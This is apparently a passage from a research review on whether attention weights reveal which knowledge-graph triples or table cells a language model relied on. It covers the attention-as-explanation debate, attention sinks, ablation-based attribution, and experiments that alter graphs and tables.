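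Another alternative scored each answer by the highest probability the model gave to any token in it, capped at 0.95. Many answers probably contain at least one token above that cap, and those answers would all get the same score. This method's AUC for Llama was exactly 0.500. The group's own detector used two scores that can't be calculated without the gold answer. The comparison therefore shows little about how the detector would perform against a good method that has the same information.

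### Two readings of a high score

Li and colleagues take a high SSR as a sign that the model reached its answer without checking it against the surrounding facts.

Alternatively, the path may be the supporting evidence, in which case a high SSR means that the model is attending to the right facts. Li and colleagues come close to this reading in an appendix, where they call the path facts "supporting triples". The preprint calls them the "essential reasoning backbone".

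The alternative makes more sense for the main experiment, because a film's director or genre cannot confirm its release year. Canedo also found that replacing every triple off the path with unrelated material changed F1 by only 0.003, so it is hard to believe that models generally need those facts to check an answer. The verification reading remains more convincing for questions that compare several items.

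But right answers had lower SSR than wrong ones in these experiments, and they should have higher SSR if attention to the path just reflected good reading. Path size could explain this, and so could a model reading only part of the path. Asked where the director of Film A was born, a model might attend almost entirely to "Film A, directed by, P" and answer "P". SSR would be high because that attention is all on the path, but the answer would be wrong. Skipping the second hop is a shortcut in the ordinary sense, but the error doesn't come from neglecting the surrounding context. Such errors could also help explain why high SSR went with a much larger drop in accuracy at two hops than at one, although the three-hop pattern doesn't obviously fit.

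Studies of related measures mostly find more attention to the evidence when answers are right. The most useful comparison is *Masking in Multi-hop QA* (Huang, Vougiouklis and colleagues, 2025), which gave models up to 20 documents and a question from MuSiQue that required combining several of them. It measured attention from the answer tokens to each document, averaged over heads, which is close to how SSR measures attention to the path. When the models were right, much more attention went to the document for the last hop, which contains the answer, whereas attention was spread more evenly when they were wrong.

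Huang and colleagues then put each question to Qwen2.5-7B 20 times, with the documents in a different random order each time. The highest attention score for any one document had a median of 2.22 when the answer was right and 1.72 when it was wrong. Keeping only the answer from the order that produced the highest score raised accuracy from 28.6% to 33.7%. This is stronger evidence than a comparison between different questions, because each question and its supporting documents stay the same across all 20 attempts, so harder questions or longer paths cannot explain the gain. However, the scores are for documents instead of triples, and the highest score does not always belong to a supporting document.

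*A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding* (2026) examined 200 table lookup questions and recorded the 20 cells that received the most attention in a model's middle layers. When Llama-3.1-8B gave a wrong answer, the correct cell was missing from those 20 in 52.8% of cases. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was missing in 74.4%. Many errors therefore occurred when the answer cell received too little attention, the opposite of what the SSR results for tables suggest. However, the two measures differ, since SSR averages over every layer and a list of 20 cells can include many cells besides the answer.

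Two other studies fit the SAS results better than the SSR results. *InterpDetect* (Tan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a small Qwen model to answer questions about company financial reports. For each attention head, it measured how similar the passage receiving the most attention was to the model's response. Hallucinations were less common when the similarity was higher. *ReDeEP* (2024), an earlier study of hallucination that Li and colleagues build on, examined attention heads that copy information from the prompt. These heads picked up the supplied information more accurately when the model had already learned the true answer than when it hallucinated.

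Attending to the evidence is not enough to produce a correct answer. Liu, Amjad and colleagues (2025), in *SelfElicit*, found that the deeper layers of several models attended much more to relevant sentences than to irrelevant ones, even when the answer was wrong. They used this attention to choose sentences, marked those sentences as important in the prompt, and asked again. For Llama-3.1-8B, the exact-match score on HotpotQA, a benchmark of multi-hop questions, rose from 58.9 to 68.5. The models had been attending to useful evidence without making full use of it. If narrow attention were the main cause of errors, we would expect emphasising that evidence to make the answers worse.

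On balance, the evidence favours treating the path as supporting evidence, at least for questions that ask for a single fact. Wrong answers do have a higher average SSR in these datasets, but Li and colleagues have not shown that neglect of the surrounding facts causes this. They acknowledge that their analysis is observational and that experiments that intervene on the model would be more informative. They also list model size as a limitation, stating that their largest model has 7 billion parameters, although their appendix includes Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion. They leave models of 70 billion or more to future work.

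## Does attention show which facts the model used?

Attention shows where a model could have directly taken information from, but not which facts the answer depended on. SSR nevertheless treats attention on a set of triples as reliance on them. Li and colleagues concede that attention weights are not faithful explanations of a model's decisions, but consider them useful for seeing how information moves through the model. The papers they cite for this are part of a dispute that began in 2019.

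### The 2019 dispute

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested the common practice of highlighting the words that receive the most attention and presenting them as the reason for an output. Their main models used a recurrent network, which reads the words in order and produces a hidden state for each, followed by a single attention layer, which takes a weighted average of those states. None of the models they tested was a transformer.

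If attention identifies the words responsible for an output, it should agree with other measures of importance. Jain and Wallace compared attention with two such measures. One is how much the output changes when a word is removed, and the other uses gradients to estimate the effect of a tiny change to the word. They compared how each measure ranked the words using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On IMDb film reviews, attention had an average correlation of about 0.37 with gradients and 0.30 with word removal. On a task that required two supporting facts, the correlations were only 0.17 and 0.11, although the model got about half of those questions wrong.

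Attention weights correlated much more strongly with gradients in a simpler network that encoded each word separately, at about 0.65 for film reviews and 0.84 for the two-fact task. This is probably because a recurrent network mixes information from different words before attention is applied, so the weight on a position doesn't correspond to a single word. Transformers also mix information between tokens, starting in the first layer. In the film graph, the tokens of "P, born in, City C" may already carry the information that P directed Film A, if the triple stating that fact came earlier in the prompt.

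Jain and Wallace kept the hidden states fixed and changed only the attention weights. For one negative film review, the model had attended to "waste", but very different weights that emphasised "was" gave practically the same prediction. Such alternatives existed for many examples, so they argued that an attention map cannot show why a model made its prediction. One exception was a model that detected diabetes in hospital notes. Changing its attention often changed the output, probably because a few words were decisive.

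Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the alternative weights. A model computes its attention with parameters trained jointly with all its others, but Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights separately for each example, without showing that any trained model would produce the replacements. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that finding a second explanation does not make the first false.

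"Attention is not not Explanation" describes four tests on text classification. The first gave every word equal weight, which barely changed the F1 score on a set of news articles (from 0.964 to 0.960). The model hardly needed attention for this task, so attention can't explain much about its answers. Another test retrained the models with different random seeds, and on some examples the attention varied considerably even though no one had tried to manipulate it.

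Next, they transferred the original model's attention weights to a simpler network that processed each word separately. On the diabetes task, this network scored 0.753 with the transferred weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself, and 0.404 with equal weights. The original model's attention therefore contained information about which words mattered.

Finally, they trained whole models to copy the original predictions while attending to different words. This worked, though the differences in attention were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found. The simpler network usually performed poorly with the new weights, scoring only 0.503 on the diabetes task.

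The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since both found that models can make the same predictions with different attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish a *plausible* explanation, which makes sense to a person, from a *faithful* one, which reflects how the model reached its output. They defend attention as a source of plausible explanations but warn against expecting it to give the one faithful explanation. SSR needs a faithful explanation, because saying that the model bypassed the surrounding facts is a claim about how it reached the answer.

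*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why anyone should use attention to show which facts a model used, when saliency methods such as gradients are designed to score the importance of each input. *Don't Take Things Out of Context* (2025) reports that attention and saliency show very similar patterns on examples of step-by-step reasoning, but only after the attention on the first token is set to zero, an adjustment that matters a great deal in modern language models.

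### Attention sinks

A head's attention weights must add up to one, even when the head has nothing useful to retrieve. Models learn to put the surplus on a token that is always available, usually the first one, which is often just a marker for the start of the text. Researchers call this an *attention sink*. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the first token sometimes gets 20–50% of all attention.

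Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, counted the heads in three Llama 3.1 models that gave the first token at least 80% of their attention on average. These made up 46% of heads in the 8-billion-parameter model, 73% in the 70-billion model and 78% in the 405-billion model. The researchers argue that attention sinks, tokens that draw a large share of attention, are useful because they stop information from different tokens from mixing too much. Changing "greatest" to "best" in a prompt for Gemma 7B affected the other tokens much more when they had removed the start marker.

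Sinks can change SSR without changing how the model treats the facts. In the earlier example, the path got 0.30 of the attention, the other triples 0.10 and everything else 0.60, for an SSR of −0.40. Suppose that on another question a stronger sink leaves only 0.15 for the path and 0.05 for the other triples. SSR falls to −0.70, although the path still gets three times as much attention as the other triples.

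The median published score leaves only about 14% of the attention for everything off the path. Unless Llama-2-7B has unusually weak attention sinks, the calculation probably left out the first token or rescaled the weights. The preprint describes listing the path triples first, so the calculation may instead have counted the sink as part of the path, which would inflate the scores.

Leaving out the first token may also exclude relevant information. *BOS Summary* (2026), which concerns models that process images and text, cites recent evidence that the attention sink holds global information that affects the output.

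### A large weight can carry little information

An attention weight is only half of what determines a token's contribution. Each token also has a *value vector*, the list of numbers that a head copies from it. The head's output is

z = Σ αⱼ · W · vⱼ

where αⱼ is the weight on token j, vⱼ is its value vector, and W is a learned matrix. If a head puts 0.80 of its attention on a token whose transformed value has length 0.1, that token's contribution has length 0.08. A token with the remaining 0.20 and a value of length 2 contributes 0.40, or five times as much. SSR would record only the 0.80 and the 0.20.

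Barbero and colleagues found a head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the start marker. The start marker has the smallest value vector and the apostrophe the largest, so the head does almost nothing unless the previous token is an apostrophe, even though its attention weights always add up to one.

Multiplying each weight by the length of its value vector would give a better measure, but it would still ignore the vector's direction. A large contribution might push the model towards "City C", towards "City D", or towards ending the sentence.

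### Heads do different jobs

SSR weights every head equally, including those that track grammar or punctuation. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, show why this is a problem. They gave Phi-3.5-mini a report on an American football game and asked for the length of a player's shortest field goal. One head attended to the three relevant distances, 27, 21 and 25 yards, while two others attended to apparently unrelated words. Averaging all the heads gave the highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token.

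AT2 learns how much weight to give each attention head. It is trained by removing random parts of the input, recording how the probability of the model's response changes, and fitting one coefficient per head to predict those changes. For a new response, AT2 scores each part of the input from attention alone, using these coefficients instead of a plain average across heads.

On question answering and summarisation with Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, AT2 predicted the effects of removing text about as well as methods that run many removals for every example. Plain average attention did consistently worse, and quite badly for Phi-3.5-mini. AT2 also beat a gradient method, so saliency methods are not automatically the better choice.

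This is the most useful comparison here for judging SSR because it checks averaged attention against the effect of removing the text. It suggests that averaging causes part of the problem and that individual heads contain a good signal. SSR could make the same correction by using learned coefficients instead of an equal average.

### Separating copied information from stored knowledge

*ReDeEP* (2024) did more than add up attention. It looked for *copying heads*, whose learned weights tend to pass a token's content on to the output. It used attention only to select the prompt tokens each of these heads attended to most. It then measured how closely the content of those tokens matched the model's internal state as it generated the answer.

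It also measured what each feed-forward layer contributes by translating the model's internal state into next-word probabilities immediately before and after the layer and calculating how much the probabilities changed. Unlike SAS, this method isolates the feed-forward step.

Neither score proves where an answer came from. The internal state can resemble a fact in the prompt because the model had already stored that fact in training, and a feed-forward layer can change the prediction by processing retrieved information instead of adding stored knowledge. *ReDeEP* also strengthened the copying heads and weakened selected feed-forward layers to reduce hallucination. This intervention is better evidence that these parts matter, but it does not identify which fact in a prompt produced a particular answer.

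### Blocking and removing parts of the input

A more direct method is to remove a fact. Cohen-Wang and colleagues define a piece of text as influential if removing it makes the model's original response less likely. In the film example, suppose the model gives "City C" a probability of 0.90. If the probability falls to 0.10 without "P, born in, City C" and stays at 0.90 without the facts about Q, the answer depended on the fact about P's birthplace, not the facts about Q.

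Researchers can remove text by blocking attention to it in every layer and head. The words keep their positions in the prompt, but the model cannot use them when it processes the rest of the text. Researchers can also block a single connection, such as the one from the answer to the triple "Film A, directed by, P". If blocking that connection does not change the answer but blocking all attention to the triple does, the model probably picked up P earlier, by a route that SSR cannot detect.

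Blocking a triple leaves a gap in the prompt, making it unlike the text the model was trained on, and this disruption could itself change the answer. Blocking an unrelated triple of the same length would provide a comparison.

Adding up the effects of separate facts, as AT2 does, also can't distinguish a two-step chain from two copies of the same evidence. Suppose a prompt contains two facts, each removed independently with a 50% chance, and the model answers correctly exactly when it has enough information. If it needs both facts, adding one raises the chance of a correct answer from 0 to 50%. If either fact is enough, adding one raises it from 50% to 100%. Each fact gets a score of 50 points in both cases, so telling the cases apart requires comparing results for particular combinations of facts.

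Removing a fact also measures how much it influenced the answer, not whether it supports the answer. If the model answers City D because of "Q, born in, City D", removing that triple will have a large effect even though the triple doesn't support an answer about the director. To show that a model answered from the supporting facts, researchers have to establish both that the facts justify the answer and that the answer depended on them.

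### Attention to triples and prose

Attention studies of graphs written as text are harder to interpret without such a test. In *Large Language Models Can Better Understand Knowledge Graphs Than We Thought*, Dai, Hua and colleagues (2024) gave two Vicuna models the same facts either as triples in random order or as fluent prose. They measured attention from the end of the prompt to the words of the correct answer, using only the last layer and summing across its heads.

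The answer words got more attention in triples than in prose. For the 13-billion-parameter model on one set of questions, their average attention score was 4.69 in triples and 2.78 in prose. Models also answered more accurately from triples. In a separate test with human-written documents, the same model's accuracy on one-hop questions rose from 48% to 73% when triples replaced the text.

Dai and colleagues suggest that the preference for triples arises because answer words get more attention in triples than in prose. But prose contains more words, so each answer word would get a smaller share even if attention were spread evenly. They partly address this by putting both versions in one prompt, where the answer words in the triples still got more attention (2.72 against 1.62). Length can't explain that difference, although position might. They did not alter the attention to test whether accuracy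 changed, so the extra attention could be a by-product of whatever makes triples easier to use.

### The weakest-link experiment

Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026), in *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, tested whether steering attention improved accuracy. Each prompt contained 18 documents, two of which were needed for the answer (the *gold documents*). They divided the documents into beginning, middle and end groups of six each. They put both gold documents in one group, at different distances from each other, or split them between two groups.

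The main tests used 1,246 two-hop questions from MuSiQue and 402 questions from NeoQA, a benchmark about fictional news events. Zhang and colleagues tested five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They tested one of these both with and without its thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering.

On MuSiQue, the distance between the gold documents mattered much less than which group they were in. Accuracy varied by an average of 1.9 percentage points within a group and 8.3 between groups. When the documents were in different groups, accuracy was closer to that of the worse group. Ministral-8B scored 29.7% with both at the beginning, 18.7% with both in the middle, and 21.5% with one in each.

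Zhang and colleagues call this the *weakest link effect*, meaning that the least visible document limits the whole chain. The name slightly overstates the result, because Ministral's score for the split documents was about a quarter of the way from the worse score to the better one.

They then added an instruction that named two documents, beginning "The answer is in Document X and Document Y". Sometimes these were the gold documents, and sometimes one or both were wrong. Naming the right documents improved every model on MuSiQue. These are the gains in percentage points when both gold documents were in the same group:

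| Model | Beginning | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.2 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| Ministral-8B | 1.7 | 7.8 | 7.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.3 | 12.1 | 11.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 5.1 | 9.5 | 7.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.0 | 8.6 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 2.6 | 5.3 | 4.8 |

The 11.49-point gain highlighted in the paper's summary is the largest for the end group, but some gains elsewhere were slightly larger. Gains on NeoQA were smaller, from 0.45 to 6.37 points, and not all were statistically significant.

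Misleading instructions lowered accuracy on MuSiQue but had little effect on NeoQA. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the structure of the questions. The steps in a MuSiQue question form a chain, while a NeoQA question may need two dates that the model can find separately. They acknowledge that NeoQA's multiple-choice format could also explain the difference.

#### Did attention cause the gains?

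Zhang and colleagues examined attention in Qwen2.5-7B on 100 NeoQA questions. They rescaled the attention so that the shares of the 18 documents added up to one, which removes the effect of an attention sink outside the documents. The gold documents' share rose when the instruction named them, mainly in the deeper layers. The same pattern appeared on MuSiQue.

They conclude that many failures come from overlooking evidence, and that models can often combine the facts once they notice them. The attention results are weaker support for this than they look. The selection favoured questions the model had got wrong without the correct instruction, and included only questions it got right with it, so there were no cases where the model was given the correct instruction and still failed. If attention shifted just as much in such cases, the shift would not be enough to explain success.

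A more basic problem is that naming the documents both redirects attention and reduces the search from 18 documents to two, which could make the facts easier to combine as well as to find. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the gain as an upper limit on the effect of overlooked evidence. The instruction also indicates that an answer exists, whereas the MuSiQue prompt otherwise allows the model to respond that the question is unanswerable.

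The instruction's promise of an answer cannot explain the whole gain. In a smaller test of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, with one gold document at the beginning and one in the middle, accuracy was 30.5% without an instruction. It rose to 46.7% when the instruction named both gold documents, and to 35.8% when it named one gold document and one wrong one. When both named documents were wrong, accuracy fell to 14.0%, even though the instruction still promised an answer. The choice of documents clearly mattered, but these results don't show whether naming the gold documents improved the model's attention or made the search easier. Increasing attention to the gold documents inside the model, without naming them, would be a cleaner test.

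#### Thinking models

In thinking mode, Qwen3-8B was less affected by misleading instructions. It also did at least as well on NeoQA with all 18 documents as with only the two gold ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the irrelevant documents prompted it to check its answer more carefully. It wrote about six times as much text as it did without thinking.

According to the paper's summary, thinking models do as well with long, noisy prompts as with only the gold documents, but the appendix reports that irrelevant documents still reduced accuracy on MuSiQue. The thinking model gained up to 5.35 points there when the prompt named the right documents, so it had not fully overcome the distraction. This evidence comes from one fairly small model, which the attention analysis did not include.

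### What attention can establish alone

Attention weights are good evidence about whether a model could copy information directly from a fact. If a head gives a triple almost no weight, it copies almost nothing from that position at that step. If every head does the same at every answer token, the model did not read the triple directly while answering, though it may have used it earlier. A large weight shows only that the head could copy information from the triple, not that the model used that information to answer.

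Attention can also be a useful predictor, whatever its causal role. Huang and colleagues improved accuracy by choosing the document order that produced the highest attention score, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues improved answers on HotpotQA by keeping only the passages that AT2 scored highest. A score can be useful in this way if it works on new questions, but SSR is harder to use on them because calculating it requires the correct answer.

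To show that a model used a fact, researchers have to intervene on that fact, such as by blocking, removing or changing it. To show that too much attention to the answer path *causes* errors, they would have to reduce that attention while leaving the prompt unchanged, and see whether wrong answers became right. Accuracy should rise if SSR measures a harmful shortcut, and fall if the path is simply the evidence.

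## What happens when a graph or table is changed?

The clearest result for graphs comes from Canedo. Models answer about as well as before when researchers replace the facts around an answer path, but accuracy falls sharply when they remove the path itself. The results for tables are more mixed. Models usually report an altered cell correctly in a simple lookup, but they often answer even when the column they need is missing, and moving rows or columns can change their answers.

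### Replacing the facts around the path

Canedo put 125 questions to six models: GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The standard prompt contained 50 triples, made up of the answer path and distractors.

The main experiment kept the path and replaced a growing share of the other triples with triples from a different question. In the film graph, this would keep the two facts that lead from Film A to City C and swap the facts about Q for facts about, say, a university. The experiment tested four of the six models, which were prompted to answer only from the supplied facts.

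| Off-path triples replaced | F1 | Cited triples that were in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.579 | 91.4% |
| 25% | 0.584 | 90.2% |
| 50% | 0.583 | 89.3% |
| All | 0.583 | 88.8% |

The total change was the 0.003 mentioned earlier (the table rounds each score), with a 95% interval from −0.019 to +0.031. The change was also small on the 48 questions that the models could not answer without a graph (+0.015, with a wider interval from −0.035 to +0.066). These questions matter because a model that already knows the answer doesn't need the graph, so recall could hide an effect.

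In another comparison, Canedo removed the surrounding triples instead of replacing them. On the 77 questions tested at every size, the six models scored 0.752 with the path alone, 0.737 with 25 triples and 0.730 with 50. These differences could be due to chance.

### Taking the path away

Canedo also gave the models a graph from a different question. When the prompt restricted them to the supplied facts, F1 fell from 0.579 to 0.005. When they could also use their own knowledge, it fell from 0.627 to 0.231.

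Nearly all of that remaining 0.231 came from recall. With the wrong graph, the models scored 0.551 on questions they could answer without a graph and 0.006 on the others. The models could not have learned the contents of a private graph in training, so they would have almost nothing to recall.

It is less clear what the models did when they could not rely on recall. Canedo attributes the near-zero score under the restricted prompt to models declining to answer, which would be the right response to an irrelevant graph. But Canedo also writes that models do not signal that the facts are wrong, and the score does not distinguish refusals from wrong answers, since both receive an F1 of zero.

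A wrong graph might also stop a model from using its stored knowledge. The models scored 0.068 lower with the wrong graph than with none, but the two prompts were also worded differently, which could explain some of the difference. Results varied a lot between models. GPT-5 scored higher with the wrong graph (0.387) than with none (0.334), while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 0.027 with the wrong graph.

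### Do models need the surrounding facts to check an answer?

These results count against Li and colleagues' suggestion that models need the surrounding facts to check an answer. They do not settle the matter, partly because Canedo did not measure attention. A model that uses only the path would also be unaffected when the other triples change, and this is the behaviour that Li and colleagues worry about. The experiment shows that models do as well without the surrounding facts as with them, but not whether a model that checked its answers would do better.

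The two studies also define the path differently. Li and colleagues define it as the shortest connection between the question and the answer, typically two to four triples out of 20. Canedo includes every triple that the correct database query uses, an average of 23 out of 50. A query includes the conditions that an answer has to meet, and 10 of the 43 questions with three or more hops placed at least three conditions on a single entity. Canedo's path therefore probably included some of the facts that could verify an answer, and the experiment did not change facts on the path.

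The evidence is weakest for long chains. All the one- and two-hop questions came from one benchmark, LC-QuAD 2.0, and all the longer ones from another, QALD-10, so an apparent effect of hop count may really be a difference between benchmarks. Many of the longer questions also had an incomplete graph:

| Hops | Questions whose graph contained every correct answer |
|---|---|
| One | 46 of 46 |
| Two | 30 of 36 |
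| Three | 11 of 23 |
| Four | 4 of 11 |

Some graphs were incomplete. For a question about where the poet Alexander Pope is buried, the graph contained facts about Alexander von Humboldt, Jenson Button and Alex Salmond. When a graph lacks the answer, changing what surrounds a path can hardly make the model's answer worse. Incomplete graphs do not explain the overall result, though, since the change was still only +0.004 on the 92 questions with complete graphs. Only 15 of those were three- or four-hop questions, so the finding is much firmer for short chains.

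### A prompt difference that looked like a context effect

Canedo first reported that graphs harmed answers to longer questions, but later retracted this claim. In the original comparison, adding a graph seemed to lower F1 by 0.082 at three hops and 0.338 at four.

When the comparison included a graph, the prompt told the models to use only the supplied facts. Without a graph, that instruction seemed pointless, so it was left out. The models were therefore free to answer from memory only when they had no graph. This mattered on the QALD questions because the models knew a good deal already, scoring 0.427 without any graph, while the graphs often lacked the answer. The effect attributed to the graph was actually the effect of forbidding recall.

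When the prompts with and without the graph carried the same restriction, the graph raised F1 by 0.809 at one hop, 0.521 at two, 0.268 at three and 0.147 at four. The four-hop gain is based on 12 questions and could be due to chance. It is unclear whether a graph can harm a model that is free to use its own knowledge. At four hops, such models scored 0.545 without a graph and 0.425 with one, but the two prompts again differed.

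Scoring can cause a similar problem. The restricted prompt required a line beginning with "Answer:", while the freer prompt let models reply in prose, which the scoring program sometimes failed to parse. The restriction appeared to lower F1 by 0.045 when the program had a fallback for parsing prose and to raise it by 0.039 when it didn't, and both results were statistically significant. The scores of 0.579 and 0.627 for the right graph therefore can't show whether the restriction makes answers worse.

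### Order, size and format of a graph

In Canedo's experiments, scattering the path triples through the prompt instead of keeping them together changed F1 by only 0.006. Enlarging the graph from 50 to 200 triples changed F1 by 0.007, and the order of the triples made no measurable difference at the larger size either.

On the 77 questions common to all sizes, F1 did not differ between the path alone and 25 triples. In the uncorrected comparison, F1 was 0.591 for the path alone and 0.737 for 25 triples, because only questions with large enough graphs could enter the 25-triple test, and those questions happened to be easier.

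F1 fell from 0.578 with the whole graph to 0.520 when Canedo gave models only the correct triples for one hop at a time, along with their answer to the previous hop. In this setup, a mistake at the first hop leaves the model with the wrong starting point for the next.

The large gap between formats on one-hop questions seems to come mostly from whether they include readable names for relations. Five of the seven formats did, and their scores were within 0.021 of each other. The two weakest, JSON-LD and RDF/XML, gave only Wikidata's codes, such as P166 for "award received". Canedo did not test those two formats with the names added, so the syntax may also contribute.

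Dai and colleagues had earlier found something similar with ChatGPT and two Vicuna models. They started from the reasoning path and added up to two neighbours per entity, for up to two rounds. The size of the graph affected accuracy less than the choice between triples and prose. They also concluded that noisy or incomplete graphs hurt larger models more. The newer models Canedo tested coped with noise as long as the path was intact, but Canedo only removed the path completely and did not test partial removal.

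### Deleting rows from a table

Researchers ran similar tests on tables before chat models became common. In *Is My Model Using the Right Evidence?*, Gupta, Bhat and colleagues (2021) tested RoBERTa, a language model they had trained to decide whether a Wikipedia infobox supports a statement, contradicts it or leaves it open. For example, judging the claim that *Breakfast in America* is a pop album lasting 46 minutes requires the rows for genre and length.

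The first test deleted table rows at random. Deleting a row can leave a statement without support, but it can't turn a supported statement into a contradicted one. The model's answers changed in impossible ways like this in about 3–6% of cases, depending on its original answer. Most of the deleted rows had nothing to do with the statement, so this low rate is not very reassuring.

Human annotators then marked the relevant rows, and the team deleted them. Without those rows, the model should have judged the statements neither supported nor contradicted. It failed to do so for 76% of the statements it had called supported and 79% of those it had called contradicted, usually keeping its original answer.

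The wording of the statements explains much of this. A version trained without tables still reached 60.5% accuracy on the standard test, compared with 74.9% for the version with tables.

In one test, the team swapped values between tables, so that the album might be given a film's length of 125 minutes, and moved the matching statements with them. The correct judgement stayed the same, and accuracy fell only slightly, from 72.0% to 69.7%. When annotators instead edited the tables to reverse the correct judgement, accuracy dropped to 44.0%.

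This is a shortcut in the ordinary sense, because the model answered without the facts that justified its answer. However, the model was fairly small and had been trained on thousands of statements written for the same benchmark, so it could have learned their patterns. Current chat models usually answer table questions without such training.

### Changing or removing the answer cell

Bhandari, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Robustness of Language Models for Tabular Question Answering*, ran cell-level tests on a range of chat and base models. They used WikiTableQuestions and counted only exact matches. These are the average scores for the larger models:

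| Change to the table | Exact match |
|---|---|
| None | 0.36 |
| Another plausible value in the answer cell | 0.21 |
| A random string in the answer cell | 0.14 |
| Answer removed | 0.07 |
| No table at all | 0.06 |

In the second and third rows, the correct answer is the new value. The models rarely gave the original answer once it was gone from the answer cell, so they mostly depended on that cell. On TAT-QA, a benchmark of financial tables, they scored 0.01 without the table, so the 0.06 on Wikipedia tables probably reflects some recall from memory.

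Recall doesn't fully explain why a new value lowered the score by 15 points, because the models could recall the original answer only about 7% of the time. A random string should be just as easy to copy as a plausible value, but it lowered the score even more. The models seem less likely to report a value that looks wrong for its column, even when it is in the right place.

Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Table Says Otherwise*, test newer models and make the conflict with memory more explicit. They built two versions of a football database, one with real facts and one with altered details such as capitals, stadiums and birthplaces, but with the links between tables intact. They wrote 214 pairs of matching questions at three levels: reading one row of one table, following links between tables, and finding or comparing several rows, often by date. A judge model marked both the answer and a short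 explanation.

| Model | One row, real / altered | Linked tables, real / altered | Several rows, real / altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 98.4% / 100% | 94.9% / 88.6% | 94.6% / 89.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 100% / 100% | 94.9% / 84.8% | 77.0% / 58.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 98.4% / 96.7% | 89.9% / 69.6% | 66.2% / 55.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 88.5% / 68.9% | 78.5% / 35.4% | 40.5% / 31.1% |

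The three stronger models in the table followed altered facts almost perfectly when they only had to read one row. All four did worse on altered facts once they had to follow links between tables.

Wang and Liu conclude that models fall back on familiar knowledge as reasoning gets harder. Their evidence is suggestive, though the gap widened at each level only for GPT-5.4-Mini. They read the explanations for answers that changed and often found real-world facts in place of the altered ones. But they have not yet tested the models without tables or counted how many wrong answers match the real database. The program also chose the entities for the two versions separately, so a pair may ask about different players or clubs, which could account for some of the gap.

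### Answering when the evidence is missing

Deleting a needed column gives a stricter test, because the right response is to stop without answering. In *TrustDABench*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) altered spreadsheets and data files so that they no longer supported an answer to the questions. They removed columns, values, files or structural markers, inserted contradictory values for the same fact, or gave two different columns the same header. Ten experts checked the changes. Eight models then worked on the files with Python and other tools.

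A model scored 1 for refusing or asking for clarification with the right reason, and 0.5 for noticing the problem but answering anyway. GPT-5.5 did best, averaging 24.2%, though it gave no valid refusal in about two-thirds of cases. Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 13.6%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 7.0%.

Missing information was much easier for the models to detect than contradictory information. The average score across all models was 16.5% when something was absent and 0.5% when values or headers conflicted. In a closer analysis of one of the two datasets, about three-quarters of the failures were answers that did not mention any problem. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the models' tendency to carry through a calculation that runs without checking that the data support it.

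A model may fail in this way while still using information from the file, rather than recalling an answer. If the file lacks the column for net sales, for example, the model might use gross sales without checking that the column fits the question. Prompts that warned models about possible defects improved the scores, but the scores remained low.

### Moving rows and columns

Unless a question refers to position, shuffling a table should not change its answer. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Order*, tested this on small tables, averaging 10–12 rows and 4–5 columns. They removed questions about the first or last row and the like, and a judge model scored each answer from 0 to 1. On WikiTableQuestions, the scores were:

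| Arrangement | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Rows reversed | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Columns reversed | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Rows and columns shuffled | 0.78 | 0.68 |

Dong and colleagues suggest that columns matter more because the tables are written out row by row. Moving a row leaves its contents in the same sequence, while moving a column changes the sequence inside every row.

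They also used an open model's own gradients to search for the most harmful arrangement. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a random shuffle lowered the score from 0.46 to 0.31, and the arrangement found by the search lowered it to 0.22. In one example, the model had to find the competition with the highest average attendance, 62,202. Attention from the answer to that cell fell from 0.0082 to 0.0025 after the rearrangement. This fits the idea that the model lost track of the evidence, but it is a single case. The failed answer also ended with a maximum of "62", which looks like the start of the right number, so the model may have found the cell but failed to finish writing the number.

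Other studies differ on how much order matters. Bhandari and colleagues found that swapping rows lowered their larger models' scores by six points, while swapping columns lowered them by only one. *TrustDABench* measured how often a harmless change made a model fail a question it had previously solved, and reordering rows or columns was among the changes with the least effect. The models in that benchmark could write code, which can select a column by name wherever it is. *MMTU* (2025), a large benchmark of table tasks, found that frontier models at the time were still sensitive to shuffled rows and columns. They also did worse on longer tables, but table format, such as CSV or HTML, mattered less as models improved.

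Position can also affect whether a model notices a faulty entry. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables*, moved rows containing errors that could affect the answer, such as missing or implausible values. The contents of the table and the correct answer stayed the same. The team then counted how often a model found every such row without using code:

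| Model | Faulty rows near the front | Faulty rows near the end |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 43.9% | 60.6% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 47.8% | 59.4% |
| Qwen Plus | 61.1% | 72.8% |

Spreading out the faulty rows without changing their average position lowered the rate by 8–16 points compared with keeping them close together. The advantage of later rows was smaller when the models could inspect the table with code.

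Triples probably withstand reordering better because each one includes its own relation. This is an inference, since no experiment here compares the same facts in both forms under the same shuffles.

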